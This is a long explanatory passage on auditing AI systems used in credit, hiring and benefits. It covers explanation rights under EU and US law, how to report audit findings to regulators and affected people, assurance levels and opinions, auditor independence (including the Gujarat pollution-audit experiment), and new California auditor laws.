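A mobile phone company refused an Austrian a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that the person was entitled to know which personal data the assessment used and how (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied".

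The court said it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An auditor could test, on the regulator's behalf, whether the explanation matches the model.

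Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems the Act lists by use, such as those in hiring and credit (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". A lender could describe the main elements accurately without saying what would have changed the result. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that Article 86 explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

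The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that this may limit its practical effect, since EU data protection law contains an equivalent right. Under the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the main rules for these high-risk systems are postponed to 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. Article 86 is not postponed, but it depends on that classification, so it is unclear how much people can use it before December 2027.

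US law has long required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason, although the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is enough.

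Under the commentary, a lender may use either baseline from the worked example, applicants who barely passed or all applicants. Two lenders with the same formula could therefore list the reasons in different orders and both comply. A notice that listed only employment would probably fail under either method, because missed payments were also a principal reason. US law thus requires accurate reasons but not the advice about what to change that the EU court had in mind.

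The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025 (NCLC, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03*, 2022). The circular was guidance, so withdrawing it did not repeal the duty to give reasons.

### The case for readable models

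A lender using a readable model does not need a second method to estimate how the model reached a decision. Anyone with the formula in the worked example can check the refusal by hand and quickly see whether the formula contains something it shouldn't. Supporters of readable models argue that decisions about people's credit or liberty are too important to leave to a model whose explanation may be wrong.

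The main reply is that simple models can make more mistakes. In FinRegLab's study, the best complex model had an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.820 for logistic regression, a statistical formula with a weight for each input. A lender could use the more accurate ranking to approve more people who would repay. FinRegLab also cautions against treating its results as an argument against complexity, because the causes of default are complicated whichever model a lender uses.

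The size of the advantage is uncertain. The researchers spent less time developing their models than lenders usually do, and their data ended in 2017. A better simple model might have narrowed the gap. But even the logistic regression had 44 inputs, which is a lot for an applicant to follow. One company in the study submitted a model between the two extremes. It was complex, but many of its inputs were constrained so that each could push the predicted risk in only one direction. An auditor can test such a constraint directly, although the model as a whole remains hard to read.

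A readable model can also be unfair, because a short formula may still include a proxy for race or sex. Publishing a formula doesn't prove that a company uses it, so the auditor must compare it with live decisions. Some tasks, such as reading a scanned document or a free-text application, can't be done by any formula that a person could follow. A deployer might use a language model to extract facts from the documents and a readable formula to make the decision. The auditor could then check the extracted facts against the originals and the decision against the formula.

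Deployers should have to justify using a complex model for credit and benefits decisions based on tabular data. They can do this by building a good interpretable model on the same data and showing how many wrong decisions the complex one avoids. If the difference is small, an explanation that people can check is worth more than a slight gain in accuracy.

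## Writing the report for regulators and affected people

Regulators and the people a system affects need different things from an audit report. A regulator may have to repeat the audit or defend its result in court. A rejected applicant has to decide whether to complain, with only a few minutes to read the report and probably no statistical training. One document seldom serves both, so an auditor should plan to write at least two.

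### What a regulator needs

A regulator needs enough detail to repeat the finding or dispute it. For a hiring tool, the report might include the following.

| Item | Example | What the regulator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Version 3.2, cut-off of 70 | Check that this is the tool in use |
| Period and place of use | Warehouse jobs at two sites, January to December 2025 | Look for missing months or sites |
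| Data source | The employer's own applicant records | Ask for the same records |
| Missing data | 200 of 1,700 applicants did not state their group | Recalculate under other assumptions |
| Access | Decision logs granted, training data refused | Use its legal powers to get the rest |
| Methods | The criterion, the sample and any change of plan | Repeat the test |
| Raw counts | 170 of 500 selected | Recompute every rate and ratio |
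| Uncertainty | A 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.98 | See how close the result is to the pass mark |
| Untested matters | Whether the tool picks good workers | Decide whether to order another test |
| Payments and conflicts | The vendor chose the auditor and paid the fee | Judge how far to rely on the result |
| Auditee's response | The employer disputes how the auditor counted withdrawn applications | See which facts the two sides disagree on |

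Raw counts matter because a regulator who sees only an impact ratio can't tell how much evidence supports it. A ratio of 0.85 could come from selecting 34 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in another, which gives a 95% interval of 0.59 to 1.22. It could also come from selecting 3,400 and 4,000 people from groups of 10,000, which gives an interval of 0.82 to 0.88.

The EU already requires much of this detail in audits of very large online platforms and search engines. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), auditors must describe the methods they planned before they began, report any later changes, and justify the size of their samples. They must also attach their contract with the company. The regulation's report template has fields for each team member's name and tasks, a summary of the team's qualifications, and a declaration of interests.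 Auditors of hiring or benefits tools could use most of the template unchanged.

The auditee's response should be in its own words and separate from the findings, so readers can see who is claiming what. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that the social network X refused to follow its first auditor's recommendations on systemic risks. X's published response cited an open EU investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. Albert thought this a weak excuse, and other readers can judge it for themselves because X had to publish its reasons.

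### What an affected person needs

An affected person needs to know that the organisation used an AI system, what the system decided or recommended, what the audit found for people in their position, and how to contest the result. The notice they receive should distinguish what the software did from what any person did. For example, "We considered your application carefully" is misleading if a program rejected the application without anyone reading it.

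An overall result can be of little use to an individual reader. In the British test of police facial recognition, for example, a Black woman who learned only the overall false-positive rate would badly underestimate her own risk of a false match.

The notice also has to make clear that an audit measures how a tool treats groups, so even an excellent result doesn't show that the tool was right about a particular applicant. To contest the decision, that applicant needs the name of a person or office, a deadline, and some idea of what evidence to send. Where the law gives a right to an explanation, the notice can also include the reasons for the decision.

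The deployer has to write most of this, since the auditor doesn't know who applied or what happened to them. The auditor should still approve the sentences about the audit, because the deployer has an interest in making them sound reassuring.

### Existing formats

Two older formats, the model card and the datasheet, established the habit of documenting AI systems. In a model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, a developer states what a model is for and how well it performs, ideally for different groups of people. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues described, records where the data in a dataset came from and how people collected and labelled them. Developers usually write both about their own work. Neither format covers what an outsider was allowed to check or how a particular employer has set up the tool.

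*Annex IV* of the EU's AI Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation for a high-risk system. They include the system's purpose and version, the main design choices and trade-offs, the origin of the training data, the arrangements for human oversight, and the system's accuracy for particular groups. The provider must also include signed and dated test reports, a record of changes, and a plan for monitoring the system after launch.

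Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, the provider must write this documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. Its readers are public authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that carry out some conformity assessments. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), these duties are among those postponed to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional.

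Annex IV of the EU AI Act is better seen as evidence for an audit than as an audit report. It covers the provider's system but not the cut-off an employer chose or the people who applied there. It also doesn't include the auditor's identity, access or fee, or instructions for applicants who want to complain.

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a format for the audit itself, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. An audit card answers six groups of questions:

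- who the auditors are and what expertise they have
- what they evaluated, and which changes would make the result out of date
- how they evaluated it, and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time and computing power they had
- how the company chose and paid them, and what conflicts of interest they have
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can send corrections

The auditors also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout.

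Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 published evaluations of advanced models, some by developers and some by outsiders, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection, pay and conflicts of interest. No evaluator reported what would make the findings obsolete. The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so an evaluator who disclosed having no reviewer and explained why could get full marks for that item.

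These reports date from October 2023 to February 2025, and some evaluators now disclose more, as METR did in its investigation of OpenAI's agents. The 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined were not much help to evaluators. Eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process, and two called for disclosure about access.

The audit card checklist has no items for raw counts, missing data or the auditee's response, and it leaves the details of each test to other guidance. It covers whether the summary is accessible to non-technical readers, but not whether people affected by a decision can find out how to contest it. An auditor of a benefits tool could use the card for the regulator's report but would still have to write the claimant's notice from scratch.

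### Whether readers understand the results

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers understood measures of bias. Participants used a dashboard, rather than an audit report, about a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The dashboard showed four measures for each group, including the impact ratio, with short explanations and examples.

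Forty-two of the 70 participants correctly named the group that the system treated worst for a characteristic they chose. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the characteristic ("gender") instead of the group ("female"). The participants did worse on a test of how well they understood the dashboard, with a median score of 40% before they used it for the tasks and 43% afterwards.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their confidence correlated more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26). HR employees did no better than job seekers. The participants who found the worst-treated group spent longer on the task but didn't understand the measures any better.

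The study used invented data and a single online session with nothing at stake, and a dashboard with several pages is harder to follow than a short notice. Still, the results suggest that lay readers can often find the worst-treated group if the report displays it clearly, but may not know what to conclude from it. Even specialists can make mistakes in interpreting results. Verheyden and colleagues correctly explain that an impact ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but later wrongly describe a high ratio as a sign of unfairness.

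An auditor can test a draft notice by showing it to a few people like those who will receive it. "Does this mean the program was right about you?" and "What would you do next?" are better questions than "Is this clear?", because readers' confidence only weakly tracked their understanding.

Officials may also need help understanding the report. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers lack time and technical knowledge, and often read evaluation reports only for the main points. Although this evidence comes from only ten interviews, it is a good reason to start the regulator's version with a one-page summary.

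### Rewriting "the tool passed its bias audit"

The sentence "the tool passed its bias audit" doesn't give either reader what they need. Take the tool from the earlier example, which met the four-fifths rule with an impact ratio of 0.85. With some invented details about the employer, the finding for a regulator might read:

> We tested version 3.2 of the tool at the employer's cut-off of 70, using its records of all 1,700 people who applied for warehouse jobs in 2025. The tool selected 400 of 1,000 applicants from group A (40%) and 170 of 500 from group B (34%). Group B's impact ratio was 0.85, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.98. The observed ratio met the criterion of 0.80, but we cannot rule out a true ratio below it. The tool also selected 76 of the 200 applicants who did not state their group. Depending on which groups they belong to, the observed ratio for all applicants could be from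 0.62 to 1.20. We did not test whether the tool selects good workers or examine what recruiters did with its selections. The employer refused us access to the training data. The vendor chose us and paid our fee. The employer's response is in Annex 2.

An applicant from group B might receive this:

> We use a computer program to choose which applications our recruiters read. It did not select yours, so no recruiter has read it. Outside auditors, paid by the company that sells the program, checked how it treated people who applied in 2025. It selected 40 out of every 100 applicants from group A and 34 out of every 100 from your group, group B. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap. The gap was within the limit the auditors used, but some people did not state their group, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. The audit did not check whether the program was right about you. You can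 ask a recruiter to read your application by writing to Maria Lopez at the address below by 14 March. This is free and will not affect any future application.

The applicant's version leaves out the ratio and the interval, but keeps the gap, the missing data and who paid. It also avoids the word "passed", which an applicant could easily take to mean the program is fair. Some employers will object to such a notice because it will probably invite complaints. Some of the complaints will be justified, since a recruiter may find good candidates among the applications nobody had read.

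### Levels of assurance

Financial auditors tell readers how much work supports a conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to state that the accounts are right in all important respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, mainly asking questions and comparing figures, and states only that they found nothing to suggest a serious error. The EU's platform audits require reasonable assurance, which the European Commission defines as "a high but not absolute level of assurance".

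The amount of evidence an audit needs depends on materiality, the size of error that would change the conclusion. In the hiring example, group B's ratio is at least 0.80 if the tool selected at least 160 of the group's 500 applicants. The records show 170 selections, so 11 false entries would be enough to make a failing tool appear to pass.

For limited assurance, the auditor might check that the totals add up and ask staff how they record selections. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might pick 50 of the 170 entries at random and trace each one to the tool's log. If 11 of the 170 were false, this check would miss all of them only about 2% of the time.

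### Qualified opinions

Financial auditors can also choose between four kinds of opinion, which carry over to AI audits fairly well.

| Opinion | Meaning | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The auditee met the criteria | Every group's ratio is at least 0.80, and the data are nearly complete |
| Qualified | It met them except in a stated respect | The ratio is high enough among applicants whose group is known, but 200 others are unknown |
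| Adverse | It failed in an important and widespread way | Group B's ratio is 0.6 across most jobs |
| Disclaimer | The auditor has too little evidence to decide | The employer withheld the decision logs |

The tool in the example deserves a qualified opinion at best. The unknown applicants could bring the ratio below 0.80, so a stricter auditor might issue a disclaimer. Either opinion applies only to the 2025 records. If the employer claimed that the tool's true ratio is at least 0.80, the auditor could not confirm that claim with reasonable assurance, because the interval goes down to 0.74.

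Under the EU's platform rules, an audit opinion can only be positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion on any legal duty makes the overall opinion on those duties negative. As a result, 18 of the 19 platforms got negative reports in the first year, according to *From regulation to reality* in the trade magazine Compact. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that in the second year, 19 platforms received negative opinions, one received a positive opinion, and one received a positive opinion with comments.

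An overall grade that nearly every platform fails doesn't distinguish a platform with one minor breach from one with many serious breaches. Some auditors have themselves brought back an intermediate grade. The public audit report on Google Play from Google (2025) labels partial compliance "negative – except for" and shows which of these shortfalls the company has already fixed. Readers learn more from the conclusion on each duty than from the overall opinion, so a report should give those conclusions at least as much prominence.

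Grades can also be worse for platforms whose auditors admit gaps in their evidence. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. TikTok's auditors wrote that they lacked the evidence to tell whether users' choices had properly changed its recommendations throughout the audit period, and TikTok received a negative conclusion. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had "validated with reasonable accuracy" how it separates children from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure, and YouTube received a positive conclusion.

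One firm audited TikTok and another audited the other three, so the pattern may reflect the two firms' habits. Even so, an auditor who admits a limitation should not reach a harsher verdict than one who makes an unsupported claim. Auditors who cannot tell should issue a disclaimer, and a positive conclusion should require published evidence.

Disclaimers can also be abused. In the first year, auditors declined to give conclusions on systemic risks for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the European Commission was already investigating them. The auditors' industry group argued that the Commission might have important evidence that auditors hadn't seen. Albert replies that declining removes independent scrutiny where it is most needed, and suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them. X's first auditor gave conclusions, some of them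 negative, despite an investigation, but its second auditor withheld them. A better course is to give a conclusion based on the available evidence and state what might change it.

A report should also list every criterion, including those without a conclusion. X's *Independent Audit* (2024) discloses that it left out duties for which there was insufficient evidence, but a reader who looks only at the conclusions could easily miss the omission.

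### Publication and confidentiality

A full report may contain trade secrets, personal records or unfixed security flaws. As with security findings, the regulator usually gets the full report and the public gets a summary. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for general-purpose models under the AI Act, in which the most sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality and the public gets a summary of the training content.

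Under the Digital Services Act's redaction rules, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a platform may remove information from the public version of a report if publishing it might reveal confidential information, create significant security vulnerabilities, undermine public security or harm users. The platform must send the complete report to the national regulator and the European Commission, with its reasons for the redactions. The Commission says that redactions should be exceptional and that the platform must justify each one.

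Trade secrets are a weak reason for withholding material from the regulator itself, because authorities that apply the AI Act must protect them, including source code (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). Companies may still cite trade secrecy to resist disclosure, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes such claims as one of the real obstacles to enforcing the Act.

Layering limits what outsiders can check. Solarova and colleagues could not see the confidential annexes, which contained the detailed technical procedures, so they could not check whether YouTube's auditors had better evidence than the public report showed. A regulator can check, but it may not have the time, and the public would have to trust its conclusions.

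The public version should include everything that supports the finding unless there is a specific reason to remove it. Competitors learn very little from knowing that a tool selected 170 of 500 applicants, or from the version number, the dates, the access the company refused and the matters nobody tested. Source code, model weights and individual records can appear only in the regulator's copy. The report should note each redaction and its legal ground, and give an end date if the reason is temporary, such as a security flaw that the company is still fixing.

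Very small groups need special care because a count can reveal what happened to individuals. If a report lists three applicants from a small ethnic group and no selections among them, anyone who knows one of the three learns that the tool rejected that person. Hiding the figure may not be enough. If the report gives 570 selections in total, 400 from group A and 170 from group B, readers can work out by subtraction that the third group had none. The auditor then has to merge groups or hide a second figure. The dashboard in Verheyden and colleagues' study handled this sensibly by showing a small group's name and size with the label "not enough data", so readers at least knew the group existed.

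The public and confidential versions also have to agree. A company could publish a favorable summary of a critical report, and few readers would find out. To prevent this, the auditor should write both versions and send both to the regulator. The public summary should include every negative conclusion, qualification and refusal of access from the full report.

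## Choosing a credible auditor

Most readers of an audit report can't repeat the work, so they have to judge it partly by who did it.

### What makes an auditor credible

An auditor's credibility depends on independence, competence, access and consequences. An auditor is independent if they lose nothing by reporting an unwelcome finding. The competence they need depends on the claim being audited, since someone who can measure an impact ratio may not know how to hijack an agent. Access is what a contract or law entitles the auditor to see. Consequences are what an auditor faces for approving a bad system, such as a lawsuit or the loss of a licence.

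An auditor can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A university researcher with no ties to a vendor may never see its decision logs, while a consultant with full access may be hoping for more work from the vendor. Auditors often face no consequences for a bad audit, because in most places anyone can call themselves an AI auditor without a licence that could be revoked.

Fees are only one threat to an auditor's independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) argues that evaluators must also be free from undue influence by whoever supplies their computing power, data and access to models. In the documents it studied from 12 African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control these resources had at most partial independence. The sample is small, but the concern applies elsewhere too. METR, for example, took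 no fee for investigating OpenAI's agents but relied on free use of OpenAI's models.

### Comparing the candidates

| Auditor | Independence | Competence | Access | Consequences of a bad audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist firms | May depend on a few clients | Strong on testing AI | Whatever the contract allows | Damaged reputation, perhaps a lawsuit |
| Accounting firms | Professional rules, but many also sell consulting | Strong on records and controls, uneven on AI | Whatever the contract allows | Lawsuits, fines, loss of licence |
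| Academics and journalists | Usually no fee from the auditee, though some academics rely on company grants | Academics are strong on methods, journalists on tracing harm | Public products, records requests, leaks | Retraction, damaged reputation |
| Civil society groups | No fee from the auditee, but often a public position on the issue | Close knowledge of the people affected, varied technical skill | Much the same as journalists | Loss of public trust |
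| State audit offices | Usually protected by law from ministers | Strong on public administration | Legal powers, mostly over public bodies | Criticism in parliament |
| Government institutes | Independent of companies, but answerable to ministers | Strong on advanced models | Often voluntary agreements | Few formal ones |

None of these candidates does well on every test, so the best choice depends on the claim being audited. A specialist firm can measure a hiring tool's impact ratio, but an accounting firm may be better at checking that the employer's records are complete. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some of the necessary skills subcontract or form consortia. A welfare agency could use the same approach and include a claimants' group to advise on which errors do the most harm.

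Journalists, academics and civil society groups can choose their own targets. ProPublica investigated COMPAS for racial bias, which the developer was unlikely to hire it to do. If companies chose every auditor, the systems that most needed an audit might never get one. Campaign groups do face the objection that they decided on their conclusions in advance, and the best answer is to publish their criteria before testing and their data afterwards.

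### The Dutch review of nine algorithms

A state audit office checks how a government spends money and runs its services. In this role, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2022) examined nine algorithms in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government*. It had already published a framework of basic requirements for governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics.

Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six, including the police's system for predicting crime, exposed the government to risks such as poor control over the algorithms' performance, bias, and unauthorised access to data. The Court chose the nine algorithms itself, so the result doesn't mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

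The Court could require ministries to give it information, whereas reporters had to use a public records request to examine Amsterdam's welfare model. It also did not depend on the agencies for future business. But it can't order an agency to switch off an algorithm, so its findings take effect only if ministers or parliament act on them. Its powers also mostly cover central government. They don't extend to a private employer's hiring tool, and a city's own audit office would normally examine the city's welfare model.

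### Government testing institutes

CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain have some of the strongest technical skills among public bodies, as their joint work on agent hijacking showed. Neither depends on fees from developers, but both belong to governments with their own interests in the AI industry.

In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce gave CAISI its present name and a mission that included guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Nothing suggests that politics distorted CAISI's later security comparison of a Chinese model with American ones, and CAISI published its method, so readers could see the comparison's limits. Still, a tester with a duty to promote one country's industry is not neutral between that industry and its rivals. An institute would be more credible if its director had a fixed term and it could publish results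 without a minister's approval.

An institute may also take part in a government test that it couldn't have run alone. Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises by an international network of ten institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In one exercise, Kenya's institute designed tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Kenya might therefore be unable to check the results for itself.

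### When the auditee chooses and pays

In most commercial audits, the company under audit chooses the auditor, negotiates the scope and pays the fee. An auditor with ten clients who pay equal fees loses a tenth of its income if one leaves. Without lying, it can keep a client happy by agreeing to a narrow scope, accepting a weak explanation for missing data or describing a serious fault in mild language.

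Letting a company choose its auditor can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a hiring tool should fail its audit, but auditors differ over how to treat missing data, so each has a 30% chance of passing it. A company that hires an auditor at random gets a pass 30% of the time. If it can ask three for a preliminary opinion and hire the most favourable, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, assuming their judgements are independent.

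Competition can lower the quality of audits because buyers can compare prices more easily than quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that a credible market would also keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

An auditor that also sells consulting to its client risks losing more than the audit fee if it writes a critical report. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its financial auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after concealing large debts, and Andersen collapsed soon afterwards.

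One reason to keep the auditee paying is that the cost falls on the business that profits from the system. Another is that a company may cooperate more willingly with an auditor it has hired. Auditors also have reputations to protect, but reputation is a weak safeguard if nobody repeats the audits, because outsiders can't tell whether a system passed because the audit was careless.

### The Gujarat experiment

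The best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution control in India. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and the plants chose and paid their auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 plants over two years, randomly placing 233 under new rules and keeping the others under the old system.

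The new rules made four changes:

- The experimenters assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' pollution readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates such as soot. Independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing convenient numbers instead of making random mistakes.

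Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the plants that had polluted most. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives, rather than the auditors' character or skill, caused much of the false reporting.

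The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A government that copied the random assignment but not the repeat measurements might get a much smaller benefit.

Some AI audits are also harder to check than pollution audits. A chimney's emissions are measurable and have a legal limit, and another engineer can measure them again soon afterwards. An audit of a hiring tool's impact ratio is fairly similar, because someone else can recalculate the ratio from the same logs. But two competent teams auditing whether an advanced model could help with a cyberattack may test different things and reach different conclusions. It would be hard to tie those auditors' pay to accuracy when nobody knows the right answer.

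Random assignment also needs interchangeable auditors. Many statisticians could do a standard bias audit, but far fewer people can study the internals of a leading developer's newest model. Gujarat's plants had reason to cut pollution because the regulator could penalise or close them, and truthful audits of an AI system would probably change less if nobody could act on them. The experiment therefore strongly supports assigning and centrally paying auditors of hiring, credit and benefits tools, but it is only weak evidence about audits of the most advanced models.

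### Ways to make auditors more independent

A regulator could apply the Gujarat approach by imposing a levy on organisations that use high-impact systems and paying auditors from the proceeds. It would choose auditors at random from those on an approved list who have the right skills. A company could object to an auditor who also works for a competitor, but could not choose the replacement. The fee has to be high enough to pay for careful work, since a central fund that always accepts the lowest bid would also get poor audits.

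Repeating some audits would make dishonesty riskier. Suppose the regulator repeats a random 20% of audits, and a repeat always exposes a false report. An auditor who falsifies one report has a 20% chance of being caught. Over five false reports, the chance of being caught at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Publishing the results of these checks would also give buyers some evidence of each auditor's quality.

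Rotation limits how long an auditor can work for one client. The EU's Digital Services Act limits auditors of very large platforms to ten consecutive years, which is long enough for a close relationship to form. A shorter limit would cost more, because each new auditor has to learn the system. One compromise is to rotate lead auditors more often than firms.

Cooling-off periods restrict business or employment ties between an auditor and the company it audits, before or after the audit. Under the same Act, an auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must not do so for 12 months afterwards. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. These matter because an evaluator's most likely next employer may be the company under evaluation.

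Liability would make auditors pay for negligence. The client can usually sue under its contract with the auditor, but it has little reason to if it wanted an easy pass. Someone whose application was rejected by the audited system has more reason to sue, but no such contract. A law could let affected people sue auditors who ignored clear evidence. If liability is too broad, though, auditors may refuse to reach conclusions, as some auditors of online platforms already have. It makes sense to penalise careless or dishonest work but protect honest judgements that later prove wrong.

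An oversight board could combine several of these remedies. Raji's proposal for a board that certifies auditors has a precedent in the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The PCAOB inspects accounting firms' work and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for advanced AI, with government approval of its standards and the power to revoke accreditation. An AI oversight board would also need protection from the industry, since it could become lenient if the firms it oversees controlled its budget or appointments.

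### An international standard and California's laws

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures by which companies govern their AI. It adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditors' competence, to the general rules for certification bodies. The standard helps buyers identify a qualified certifier, but the certificate covers procedures, so a company with a certified management system could still have a hiring tool with a poor impact ratio.

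California has gone further by regulating auditors directly. Its governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 creates a compulsory register, and SB 813 creates a voluntary status for expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. The table draws on the legal texts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

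| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Anyone who audits controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law | Auditors who apply for the special status |
| Main deadline | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | State agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| Payment by the auditee | Allowed, if reasonable | Allowed at market rates, but not if it depends on the results |
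| Competence | The team must have the necessary skills | The agency must consider the applicant's expertise and methods |
| Penalty | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | Suspension or loss of the status |

AB 1405 prohibits auditors from evaluating a system they helped to design or operate. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who had an important role in the audited matter at the company during the previous 12 months. In their reports, auditors must disclose what they didn't assess and any major gaps in their access. They must keep their evidence for ten years and can't punish employees who report violations.

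The law's limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit became weaker as it passed through the legislature. *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an original version that banned auditors from taking such jobs for 12 months after an audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could finish a favourable report and immediately apply for a job with the company.

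AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. This avoids duplicate rules, but those standards were written for a profession whose main work is not testing AI. If an accountant breaks the law, the state accountancy board investigates. Registration also requires little. Auditors submit their procedures and list their qualifications, but they don't have to pass an examination, and the register must state that California does not endorse them.

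SB 813 does not require companies to hire its approved auditors. An early version would have given them a stronger reason to do so. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified its system. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence of whether the developer took reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. This is an improvement, because legal protection for certified systems would have given companies more reason to hire lenient auditors.

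Neither law stops an auditee from choosing its own auditor. Banning fees that depend on the result removes the most direct pressure on an auditor, but an auditor on a fixed fee may still want to please a client that could hire it again next year.

### The proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on those they audit. Their accreditation scheme would have several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so an expert in information security would not automatically qualify to assess a model's behaviour.

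Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can give.

- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems.
- Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a review of risks across the company. The proposal recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
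- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The levels describe how deep the audit goes, not how safe the company is, so a thorough Level 2 audit could find serious problems that a Level 1 audit would miss. They also imply that even the best audits today can't rule out that a developer deceived its auditors, so a buyer should be suspicious of any auditor who promises to rule it out.

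Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and would benefit from greater demand for audits. However, several of the paper's proposals would restrict auditors' business.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for developers of the most advanced models:

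1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how they behave.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
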